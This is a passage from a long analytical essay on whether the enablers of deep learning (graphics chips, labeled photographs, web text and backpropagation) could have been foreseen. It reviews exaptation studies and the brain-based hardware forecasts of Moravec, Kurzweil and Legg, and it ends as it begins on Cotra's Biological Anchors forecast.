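The main objection to her argument comes from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that the methods that make the best use of growing compute win in the end. On this view, neural networks won on their merits and would have done so on any hardware that became powerful enough. Google's 2012 experiment supports this, since it worked on ordinary CPUs, though the unsuitable hardware made it expensive.

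Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind set out the objection in Computer Architecture Today and reply that the dominance of one approach may itself be the largest effect of the hardware lottery, because nobody gives the alternatives a fair trial. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, so researchers have little reason to try a large one. If they are right, the approach that seems to make the best use of compute is the one that best suits the chips we happen to build.

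This reply is strong for the years since makers began designing chips for neural networks, but weaker for 2012, when nobody had yet designed a graphics card around them. Even then, the hardware favored neural networks over rivals such as support vector machines, which fetched too much data from memory to suit a graphics card. If memory had become cheap and fast while arithmetic stayed expensive, these rivals would have gained more. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware, and the same difficulty applies to Sutton's claim. Most likely, neural networks would have succeeded eventually on CPUs, and graphics cards determined when they succeeded and by how wide a margin.

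### Public for decades, but untested at scale

Graphics cards could not train a network until their makers changed them, and ImageNet did not exist until Li's team built it, but backpropagation appeared in *Nature*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, 26 years before AlexNet won. A forecaster in 1990 could easily have found the method, but would have had a hard time judging whether something that worked with hundreds of weights would work with millions.

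Nobody could prove that training would avoid bad local minima. Minsky thought that the method converged slowly and "cannot learn anything difficult", and he and Seymour Papert warned in 1988 that methods of this kind break down on larger problems. Terrence Sejnowski had some evidence against them. He had trained a network with 18,629 weights that handled new examples well, although people had told him that so many weights would make it memorize its training examples. But AlexNet would have over 3,000 times as many weights. Researchers could settle the question only by training much larger networks, which required computers that did not yet exist.

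Backpropagation's use in deep learning was foreseen more clearly than that of GPUs, since Werbos and Rumelhart both proposed it for training neural networks. But none of its inventors said when it would matter, and they didn't predict how large its effect would be. The 1986 paper ended by suggesting only that its results made it worth looking for "more biologically plausible ways" of doing the same thing.

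The hardest part of foreseeing backpropagation's success was knowing which forecaster to trust. In the early 1970s, a student who said he had got the idea from Freud was right about it, while one of the most respected researchers in AI dismissed it. Ten years later Hinton, whose name the method helped to make, was arguing against it too, so a sensible funder would have turned it down at either time.

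## How often inventions find unplanned uses, and how the four cases compare

Graphics chips, labeled photographs, web text and backpropagation are famous because they worked, so they are a poor guide to how often inventions find new uses. Researchers have tried to count such reuse in medicine, patents, physics and coal tar chemistry. None of their figures supports Andriani and Cattani's claim that "many, if not most" human artifacts started as something different.

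### New uses for old drugs

Drugs are the easiest inventions to study, because a regulator records what each one is for. In the United States, a company needs approval for a specific use before it can sell a drug, but doctors may then prescribe it for other conditions. *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio) takes the approved use at launch as a drug's original function and looks for functions that emerged later. It classes about 42% of the new functions as exaptations. Most of the radical innovations in the sample were exaptations, and nearly all were in markets far from the drug's first one.

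To decide what counts as an exaptation, they imagined a cake pan that turns into a Frisbee. A designer who only thinks of throwing the pan has not exapted it, and neither has one who designs a Frisbee but never sells it. The exaptation happens when people start buying the pan as a flying toy. This rule makes counting easier because nobody has to guess what an inventor had in mind. But it also means the 42% can't show how many of the new uses were surprises, since a company might have planned some of them from the start.

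The method also misses any change of function before a drug goes on sale. Viagra, one of the paper's examples, began as a treatment for high blood pressure. But American regulators first approved it for erectile dysfunction, so by this method that is its original function.

The 42% figure is a share of new uses, not of drugs, so a company with a hundred drugs can't expect 42 of them to turn out to treat something else. *Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution* misquotes it as showing that about 40% of drugs "started as something else". Andriani and Kaminska (2020), in *Exploring the dynamics of novelty production through exaptation*, give the figure as about a third and say it covers potential uses, not ones that reached the market. This mismatch is puzzling because Andriani also co-wrote the paper the figure comes from.

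In a sample of 143 new uses for existing drugs, practicing doctors discovered 82, or 57%, without the involvement of company or university researchers. Trials before approval test a drug on a selected group of patients. Once the drug is on sale, doctors give it to people with other illnesses as well, and some doctors notice an effect that nobody was looking for.

Even that share may be too low, because the sample came from published articles. *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* (von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong) points out that doctors often have little incentive to spread a discovery beyond their own patients. A company that hopes to sell more of a drug has a strong incentive to publish.

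### Eight discoveries from coal tar

Andriani and Kaminska studied eight radical innovations, nearly all of them medical, that came from coal tar between 1856 and 1952. They found that in four cases the discoverer was not trying to meet the need that the discovery met. William Perkin, for example, was trying to make the malaria drug quinine when he produced a purple substance that became the first industrial synthetic dye. In 1952 doctors testing iproniazid as a tuberculosis treatment found that it made patients euphoric, and it became the first antidepressant. The first antipsychotic and the first synthetic drugs for fever and pain were also by-products of other research.

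In the other four cases the discoverer did have the need in mind. The surgeon Joseph Lister had spent years working on infected wounds when he read that carbolic acid had stopped the smell of sewage in Carlisle. His ward notebooks, which Andriani and Kaminska found in a Glasgow archive, record that he first used the acid on 8 December 1864. That was before he read about Louis Pasteur's germ theory in 1865, although historians usually say he was applying that theory.

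The remaining three cases go back to Paul Ehrlich, a physician who knew dyes well. He noticed that the textile dye methylene blue stained bacteria and parasites more than the tissue around them, and reasoned that a dye might poison a germ without harming the patient. He tried methylene blue against malaria and proposed testing other dyes one by one until something worked. For about two decades that method produced no new drugs, and most people lost faith in it. The chemical company Bayer persisted, and in 1932 it found Prontosil, the first widely used antibiotic.

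Bayer's chemists were wrong about how Prontosil worked. In 1935 scientists in Paris discovered that the body splits the drug in two, and that the half that fights bacteria is sulfanilamide, which is colorless and not a dye. Bayer had patented sulfanilamide in 1908, and dye makers had been producing it for decades.

Andriani and Kaminska conclude that about half of the innovations were mainly exaptive. With only eight cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 84% even if the sample were random. It was not random, because the two researchers chose coal tar partly for its reputation for lucky discoveries, and three of the eight cases belong to one line of research. The study also leaves out failed attempts, and Ehrlich's two unproductive decades suggest that there were a great many.

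Their label "need absent" can also mislead. Perkin was not looking for a dye, but people had been buying dyes for centuries, and other chemists came across new colors almost weekly and ignored them. A manufacturer who wanted a cheap purple could have asked those chemists what colors they had found. The antidepressant was harder to foresee because few doctors thought a chemical could treat low mood. One of its discoverers had trouble persuading the drug's maker that the product was valuable.

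### Scores for patents and physics papers

Patents allow much larger studies, because each one cites the earlier patents it builds on. *Innovation beyond intention* covers 3.4 million American patents from 1980 to 2010. For each patent and each earlier one it cites, the exaptation score is

exaptation = similarity of content × distance between fields

A language model measures similarity by comparing the two patents' abstracts, and the patent office's classification codes give the distance between their fields. The score is high when an inventor uses an earlier invention nearly unchanged in a distant field. A 1983 Columbia University patent on inserting genes into cells had a similarity of 0.37 to its predecessor and a distance of 0.88, for a score of 0.33. Google's patent on ranking web pages scored between 0.10 and 0.33 against the seven patents it cites.

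The study then tests whether such patents are more disruptive, meaning that later inventors cite them without also citing what came before. Let *i* be the number of later patents that cite only the new patent, *j* the number that cite both it and its predecessors, and *k* the number that cite only the predecessors. Then

disruptiveness = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If six later patents cite only the new patent, two cite both it and its predecessors, and two cite only the predecessors, the result is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

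A patent has a separate exaptation score for each predecessor, and the lowest of these scores predicts disruptiveness best. When the lowest score rises by one standard deviation, predicted disruptiveness rises by 18.3%. This is a small absolute change, from 0.042 to 0.050 for the average patent. The same rise in the highest score increases predicted disruptiveness by only about 3%. Borrowing one idea from a distant field therefore seems to matter little unless the rest of the invention's ideas also come from distant fields.

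Part of the link may also be an artifact of how many patents each patent cites. The lowest of two scores is usually higher than the lowest of twenty, so patents that cite few others tend to get high exaptation scores. They also tend to look disruptive, because later inventors have fewer predecessors to cite alongside them. The regression controls for the variety of a patent's sources but not their number. The Columbia patent has a disruptiveness of 0.8 and only one predecessor in the data.

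These scores can't give a rate of exaptation by themselves, because someone has to choose the score at which it begins. They also don't show clearly whether exaptation is becoming more common. The average patent's highest score rose by 28% to 39% over the period, depending on the field, but the share of patents whose lowest score passed a fixed threshold fell.

They also don't measure surprise, which the study deliberately leaves out. Mastrogiorgio and Gilsing come a little closer to measuring it by counting the share of an invention's later citations that come from other patent classes. Inventors don't choose who cites their patents, though they may well have hoped for customers in other fields.

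*Quantifying exaptation in scientific evolution* does something similar for the 200 most-cited papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. It sorts papers into fields according to who cites whom, then measures how evenly each paper's citations are spread across *N* fields:

*S* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ) / log *N*

Here *p*₁ is the share of citations from the first field, and so on. *S* is 0 if one field supplies all the citations and 1 if every field supplies the same number. When a new field takes up a paper, *S* should rise from near 0 and then fall as the new field comes to supply most of the citations.

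P. R. Wallace's 1947 paper on graphite follows this pattern. Graphite consists of stacked sheets of carbon, and Wallace worked out how electrons move in a single sheet as a step toward the harder problem of the whole stack. Physicists at the time thought a separate sheet was a fantasy. Researchers isolated one in 2004 and called it graphene. Papers on graphene have cited Wallace's paper 613 times, compared with 33 citations from his original field. Counting only those two fields, *S* is about 0.29.

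Ten other papers had a similar pattern, making 11 of 200, or 5.5%. The researchers don't present this as a rate, and it would be a poor one because rarely cited papers could not qualify. The data also cover only physics. The researchers expected a 1950 paper on spin echoes to show a move into magnetic resonance but found no sign of it, probably because that work appears in other journals.

### Can anyone list the uses of a thing?

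A count of past reuse helps a forecaster only if future reuse resembles past reuse, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that it can't. As Andriani and colleagues summarize the argument, a product's functions depend on how it interacts with its users and surroundings. Nobody can say how many such interactions there are, so nobody can say how many functions the product has. Kauffman often uses the example of a screwdriver, which can also open a can of paint or wedge a door.

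Kauffman and colleagues conclude from this that we cannot assign probabilities to an invention's possible uses. We can say that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on four because we know all six faces. If nobody can list all the possible uses of a graphics chip, there is no set of outcomes to divide the probability among, and a forecaster who gave neural networks a 5% chance of becoming its main use would be making up the number. This claim is stronger than saying that forecasting is difficult, because it implies that more information would not help.

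*Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, describes inventors and companies who badly misjudged their own inventions. Lawyers at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, at first saw no reason to patent the laser, because light had never mattered to the telephone business. Lasers now carry most of the world's long-distance calls.

The laser is only a partial example of unplanned use. Bell Labs applied for a patent in 1958 with the words "communications system" in its title, so somebody there had seen the use that mattered most to the company, about twenty years before telephone calls traveled through optical fiber. It is much less likely that anyone in 1958 would have thought of supermarket checkouts or compact discs. A list of expected uses can therefore be very incomplete and still include the one a particular planner needs.

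Estimating a probability doesn't require a complete list of the ways an event could happen either. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing every way a house might catch fire, because the estimate covers all causes, including ones nobody has thought of. A forecaster could similarly ask how likely it is that a new kind of chip will find a large market outside its original one within ten years. The answer will be either yes or no, so the forecaster doesn't have to list the possible markets. The forecaster still needs a reason to choose one probability over another, and past rates can provide one only if they are fairly steady.

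*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) found that for almost two centuries, about 60% of American patents have introduced a combination of technologies that no earlier patent had used. The study covered patents from 1790 to 2010 and identified technologies by the patent office's codes, of which there are about 161,000. Each patent has one or more codes describing what is new in the invention. Since around 1870, the office has added new codes much more slowly than it has granted patents, so most inventions combine existing technologies. The rate of new combinations has stayed steady even though nobody could list the next year's combinations in advance. Choosing just three codes gives about 7 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, while the office had granted fewer than 10 million patents by 2010.

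This counters the claim that possibilities that can't be listed can't have predictable rates, but the rate wouldn't matter much to a planner. It counts codes rather than functions, and gives a trivial invention, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso, the same weight as the transistor. It also stayed at 60% through the arrival of electric power and computers, so it doesn't help predict when an important invention will come. Even the breadth of a combination is a weak clue to its importance. The patent on recombinant DNA, which helped found the biotechnology industry, has 24 codes, but 20 of them are in a single class.

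A better reply to Kauffman is that people can search in the opposite direction. Kauffman starts with an object and asks for all its uses. Ehrlich started with a disease and asked which of a finite number of available dyes might cure it. He didn't need to know what else methylene blue might be good for. *The Emergence of Novel Product Uses*, a study of people who turn IKEA furniture into other things, argues that starting from a problem also has a psychological advantage, because people who start from a product tend to see only what it was made for.

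Such a search works best when the new use relies on something the object already does. Andriani and Kaminska give the example of GPS, which engineers first used to guide bombs and later to guide cars. Both uses rely on finding a position, so a car maker who wanted navigation could have gone looking for GPS. Scientists also use GPS to detect volcanic ash, which weakens the signal on its way to the ground. Somebody worried about ash would hardly have thought of GPS, because it wasn't known to detect ash.

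Kauffman's argument therefore holds for discoveries like the antidepressant, where the effect was new and few people were looking for it. It is much weaker when someone already knows what they need and an existing object can do it.

### The four cases side by side

The enablers of deep learning mostly fall into that easier class. A graphics card does the same multiplications and additions for a neural network as for a game. Backpropagation computes gradients for a rocket's flight path as well as for a network's weights. The dates in the table are approximate, because it is debatable when each enabler became available. The date for graphics chips is the arrival of programmable shaders, and the date for photographs is the year Amazon opened its crowd-work site to outside customers.

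| | Graphics chips | Labeled photographs | Web text | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Drawing images for games | Sharing pictures (the labels were made for AI) | Informing and entertaining readers | Planning rocket flights, tracing rounding errors |
| Need it met | Cheap parallel arithmetic | Enough examples to train large networks | Examples that need no labeling | A cheap way to correct many weights |
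| Available | 2001 | 2005 | Mid-1990s | Early 1960s |
| First used or proposed for the new purpose | 2003–04 | 2007 | By 2006 | About 1971 |
| Years from availability to use | About 3 | 2 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Breakthrough | AlexNet, 2012 | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | AlexNet, 2012 |
| Who noticed early | Researchers in Seoul and at Microsoft | Fei-Fei Li | Language researchers, notably at Google | Paul Werbos |
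| Use foreseen? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date foreseen? | No | No | No | No |
| Size foreseen? | No | Partly, for vision only | Partly | No |
| Forecaster identifiable beforehand? | No, but close | No | Yes | No |

In all four cases the person who noticed the new use needed it, as did the doctors who found new uses for drugs. Nvidia was slow to advertise the new use of its chips, although its employee Ian Buck had co-written a paper on it. A forecaster looking for a technology's next use would therefore learn more from its unusual customers than from its maker.

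The waits before the first use were fairly short, but the waits from first use to breakthrough were longer: 5 years for photographs, 8 or 9 for graphics chips, 13 for web text and about 40 for backpropagation. This helps to explain why nobody predicted the date correctly. Each enabler needed the others, so its effect came only when the last of them was available. ImageNet, for example, had little effect until AlexNet. In 1986, someone trying to predict when backpropagation would have its effect would also have had to forecast the price of arithmetic and the growth of the internet.

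The same dependence made the size of the benefit hard to judge. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues accurately measured how much a graphics card sped up a small network. They had no way to test how useful the card would be with a million labeled photographs, because nobody had collected such a dataset yet.

The cases differ most in how well people understood the bottleneck before they found the solution. For backpropagation, they understood it very well, since Rumelhart set out to find a way to train networks with several layers. For graphics chips, the bottleneck was clear to the few people still working on neural networks. The Microsoft group's search for cheap, fast hardware was like Ehrlich's search, but with far fewer candidates to try.

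With web text, researchers had identified a real bottleneck but described it too narrowly. Banko and Brill saw the need for more data but thought that most of it would require annotation. A search based on their description would have missed the best source, the web's unannotated text.

With photographs, people disagreed about whether a shortage of data was the bottleneck. A planner who asked in 2009 what was holding back computer vision would have heard "data" from Li, "algorithms" from her doubters and "computing power" from Raina and colleagues. Each answer was partly right, but acting on only one of them would have achieved little.

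## Hardware forecasts made before 2012

A forecaster who cannot name the next enabler can still try to predict the price-performance that computers will reach. Before 2012, several people forecast AI this way. They plotted price-performance over many decades, extended the line, and looked for the year when an affordable computer would match the human brain. They gave dates, unlike nearly everyone who noticed the enablers themselves.

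### From the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the most detailed of these forecasts. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job.

The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions (single steps, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory) for each detection. Moravec therefore estimated that matching the retina would take 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

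Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because a third or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

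Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

That date allowed for a slowdown. In 1998, AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS available, 17.6 doublings short of the goal. If a machine of that speed cost $1,000, yearly doubling would have reached the goal by 2016, doubling every 18 months would have reached it by 2024, and doubling every two years would have reached it by 2033.

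The largest supercomputers would reach that level much sooner, but Moravec expected their owners to keep them for physical simulations. "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable," he wrote. By his account, computers became far cheaper from 1960 to 1990, but AI laboratories used the savings to equip more people, and each researcher still had about 1 MIPS.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that computing power set the pace of AI progress. If it did, he pointed out, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model in which the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get a computer as powerful as a brain in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget get one in year 14, but Moravec doubted that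 ten people could do enough trial and error. He preferred to wait for prices to fall exponentially, since money bought "merely linear increases" in power.

### A gaming card from 2022

NVIDIA (2022) announced the GeForce RTX 4090 as a card for "gamers and creators". It cost $1,599, according to CodeSOTA's *RTX 4090* (2026). That was within Moravec's budget of $1,000 in 1998 dollars, or roughly $1,800 in 2022, but a complete computer with the card would have exceeded it. Guru3D's *GPU Architecture* lists 16,384 arithmetic units running at 2.52 billion cycles per second. If each unit does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the card performs 82.6 trillion FLOP/s, or 83% of Moravec's figure.

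But one instruction does not always equal one FLOP. Many instructions only fetch data, compare two values or jump to another part of the program, with no arithmetic on decimal numbers. Moravec's 100 instructions per detection included such steps. One instruction can also produce many FLOP. A graphics card can multiply and add in a single instruction, and it sends each instruction to 32 threads at once.

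| What to count on the RTX 4090 | Trillions per second | Share of Moravec's 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP, using tensor cores | 165 | 165% |
| 32-bit FLOP | 82.6 | 83% |
| Instructions, counted once for each thread | 41.3 | 41% |
| Instructions, counted once for each group of 32 threads | 1.3 | 1.3% |

The third row is probably the fairest. Detecting edges means repeating the same steps at every pixel, which suits a graphics card because each thread would do useful work. By that measure, hardware in 2022 was short of Moravec's forecast by a factor of about two and a half, with most of the decade left, which is very good for a forecast made 24 years earlier. The card would do much worse on a program full of branches, where threads need different instructions.

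The forecast looks accurate only because of graphics cards. A high-end desktop CPU of 2022 had 16 cores running at about 5 billion cycles per second. At four instructions per cycle, it could execute 0.32 trillion instructions per second, about 1/130 of the card's rate.

Moravec had not counted on such cards. When the systems architect Dan Clemmensen suggested in the peer commentary that specialized chips might bring AI sooner, Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example but thought its advantage "may be fleeting". He had reason to be wary, because his robot program had never run faster than about 40 MIPS on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

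Ten years later, he still seems to have left out graphics cards. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes him as saying that the personal computers of 2008 matched a 0.1-gram brain, which on his scale is about 7 billion instructions per second. The GTX 280, a graphics card on sale that year, could do over 600 billion FLOP/s.

### Why the trend might outlive each technology

Moravec could be wrong about graphics cards and still get the date roughly right because his method did not depend on any particular chip. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his own forecasts on the same idea. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The early ones used mechanical parts, and later ones used relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. Speed per dollar rose through all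 five technologies. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and another technology to take over.

On this view, a forecaster in 1935 didn't need to foresee the transistor. People wanted cheaper calculation and would pay for it, so when one technology neared its limits, money would go to the alternatives. Moravec gave the example of experienced engineers who warned in the mid-1970s that chips could not shrink much further because their details were already close to the wavelength of the light used to make them. Chip makers solved the problem with shorter wavelengths, better insulators and other methods that had existed in research laboratories for years.

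Moravec's method depends little on correctly predicting which technology will replace ordinary transistors. He expected that within about a decade chips would start using quantum interference devices, which switch on and off through the wave behavior of single electrons. These devices never took over, but arithmetic still became cheap because chip makers kept shrinking ordinary transistors and put thousands of arithmetic units on a graphics card.

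Kurzweil used trends like these to predict that AI would "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, and that people would merge with it and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which is critical of him, gives both dates.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was more careful about uncertainty. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his estimate, with a 90% chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. The fastest in 2020 reached a little under half that speed, and one passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022.

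Legg did mention an enabler, having read that graphics cards sped up the training of deep belief networks about a hundredfold. He guessed that within ten years such networks, or one of several other methods, would perform the functions of the brain's cortex. He has barely changed his date since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds of an AI by 2028 that can do the mental tasks most people typically do.

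### Drawing the line afterwards

Anyone can find a smooth trend by looking back at many measures and keeping the one that lasted. When Kurzweil wrote, clock speed, the number of cycles a chop completes per second, had also risen exponentially for decades, but a forecaster who extended that trend would have been badly wrong. Steinkraus and colleagues used a 3 GHz Pentium 4 in 2005, and a fast desktop CPU of 2022 ran at only around 5 GHz. Kurzweil argued for using speed per dollar because it captures every kind of improvement in a computer. But he chose 49 "famous" machines, and machines often become famous by being unusually fast or cheap.

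Both men also saw the growth speeding up, but the acceleration did not last. The GTX 580 of 2010 cost $500 and offered 3.2 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Twelve years later, the RTX 4090 offered 52 billion, 16 times as much. That is one doubling every three years, or slightly faster after adjusting for inflation. According to *The pace of progress 4 years later*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was calling Moore's law finished in 2021 and still is. Price-performance kept rising, as the argument requires, but much more slowly than in the late 1990s, when it doubled every year.

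The slower the trend, the more the forecast date depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume. Scaling by number of neurons instead gives 1 million MIPS, since the brain has about a thousand times as many as the retina. Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS. These last two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if price-performance doubles every year and about 40 years if it doubles every three.

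Moravec's own forecasts moved a good deal too, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, frankly recounts.

| When he made it | Operations per second for a brain | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with funding like the Apollo program's | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with funding like a weapons laboratory's | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
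| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |

The first two forecasts were conditional on funding that never came, so they are hard to call failures. But his estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold in 24 years, and a reader in 1998 could reasonably have expected it to rise again.

*Moore's Law* describes a harsher verdict from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who attacked Ajeya Cotra's brain-based forecast in 2021. Yudkowsky said that Moravec had used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. That date doesn't match Moravec's account, probably because one refers to supercomputers and the other to $10,000 computers. Supercomputers reach any given speed many years earlier, and by Moravec's account several had passed 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s. If the 2010 date was for supercomputers, human-level AI had not been built by then even though the hardware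 was available.

### A brain-sized machine with nothing to run

That gap is the most serious problem with the method. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought that computers were already fast enough in the 1970s and that the field lacked ideas. He joked that finding them would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, made a similar point in the peer commentary, recalling that Japan's fifth-generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but had achieved little.

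Moravec made a good case that vision and hearing needed more computing power than was available. In *Ripples and Puddles* he called it "preposterous" to think that existing hardware sufficed, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data per second and a program has to test thousands or millions of hypotheses against that data. He also argued that evolution had produced intelligence by trial and error, so engineers could do the same once they had enough computing power to experiment with. The history of backpropagation supports his view, since researchers waited a long time for computers that could test it on large networks.

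Computing power was still not enough by itself. AlexNet's two graphics cards had a combined peak of 3.2 trillion FLOP/s. If each FLOP counts as one instruction, that matches about 47 grams of brain on Moravec's scale, more than a cat has. Yet AlexNet could only classify photographs, and it needed the more than one million that Li's team had labeled. A forecast based on price-performance does not cover the availability of labeled data.

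Legg accepted most of this. He wrote in 2009 that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". He therefore based his dates largely on his reading of neuroscience and machine learning, and used the hardware trend mainly to rule out a lack of computing power as a reason the dates might be wrong.

### Were they the right people to listen to?

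The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known case for the hardware forecasters in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Looking back after the release of GPT-3, Gwern was shocked at "how unsurprising and easily predicted all of this was" for anyone who had listened to the right people, especially Moravec.

Gwern's argument rests on Moravec's account of how progress would happen as well as on the date. Moravec had said that powerful supercomputers would exist for years before anyone let AI researchers use them, and that progress would come when a researcher could personally afford that much computing power. AlexNet fits this closely, since a graduate student trained it on a computer that Gwern prices at about $1,500. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that supercomputers should show intelligence "any day now", and took their failure to do so as a sign that something fundamental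 was missing. Gwern replies that nobody was trying, because no owner of a supercomputer would have committed it for years to making neural networks work.

This is more persuasive about why AI took off on cheap machines than about how much Moravec foresaw. Gwern counts him among the "diehard connectionists", people who believed in neural networks when few others did. But in 1998 Moravec told Sandberg that more specialized ways of learning seemed "much superior" to neural networks for robots. He got the decade and the price right, but he preferred the wrong method and doubted the chips that would make neural networks work. He also expected robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010 and hoped that a mass market for household robots would pay for AI, but language models, which he hadn't predicted, came first.

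An outsider would also have had little basis for trusting these forecasters over experts who disagreed. When Legg published his 90% range, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how he could be so confident when people with similar knowledge seemed to disagree. Legg answered that the few people he had asked who followed neuroscience, AI and computing trends together gave roughly similar estimates, but admitted that this was quite likely a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and neuroscience, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, adding that he doubted Tenenbaum's approach, cognitive science, would help much in building AI. Gwern had also looked at these forecasts in 2004 and thought they "smacked of numerology".

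Gwern reports knowing of nobody who made a quantitative prediction that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did. The forecasters of the 1990s and 2000s predicted the price of a machine and left its abilities vague. Gwern's 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, finds that the case has held up. AI progress since then has made Legg's and Kurzweil's dates look far less eccentric. The strongest evidence for the method is that it pointed to the 2020s at a time when, by Moravec's account, many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea and thought a few centuries more believable.

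### The budgets they left out

All these forecasts concerned how much computation a fixed sum of money would buy. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) instead estimated how much computation researchers used to train 123 notable systems published between 1952 and 2022, and fitted trends to the estimates.

Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 6 months. In late 2015, a separate group of very large models appeared, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. These used roughly a hundred times as much compute as other models of the time, and their compute doubled about every 10 months.

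Someone in 2010 who extended the old trend would have expected training compute to grow about 50-fold in ten years. At the new rate, 5.7 months per doubling, it grew about 2 million-fold. Cheaper chips can explain only a little of this. Arithmetic per dollar on gaming cards rose roughly tenfold in a decade, or perhaps thirtyfold with 16-bit arithmetic, and moving from CPUs to graphics cards gave a one-time gain of 5 to 20 times. The remaining factor, in the thousands, must have come mostly from buying more chips and running them for longer.

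Sevilla and colleagues connect the largest models to a "drastic departure in funding", with companies willing from about 2016 to spend far more than earlier trends suggested. They cite rough outside estimates that training cost $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

The exact rates are uncertain because only 19 of the systems date from before 2010, the researchers chose which systems were notable, and they first separated the very large models from the rest by eye. An earlier analysis by Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. But the break appears under any reasonable choice, and dating it to 2010 or to AlexNet in 2012 makes little difference.

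Moravec came close to seeing why budgets would grow, though he still based his date on the $1,000 machine. He noted that a robot, unlike an animal, can pass on what it has learned by copying, and he imagined factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power that would process large training sets and send the results to every machine sold. A single RTX 4090 at its 32-bit peak would need about 120 years to train GPT-3, while a thousand of them would need a little over six weeks. The thousand cards would cost $1.6 million, which is far too much for one artificial worker but easily affordable for a company that can sell millions of copies.

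When a reader named David Villa asked why governments didn't buy a supercomputer for AI, Moravec answered that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people thought it would pay off. That was true in 1998, but it stopped being true after neural networks began to win contests. The money came because graphics cards, labeled photographs and backpropagation had worked together, so a forecaster would have had to predict that success before predicting the spending.

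## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020 and how it has fared

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a forecast much like Moravec's but included the budgets he had left out. Her report estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gave a 10% chance by 2031, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, and a 50% chance by the early 2050s.

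### Compute needed and compute available

Cotra compared the compute needed to train transformative AI with the compute a developer could buy in each future year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could buy enough.

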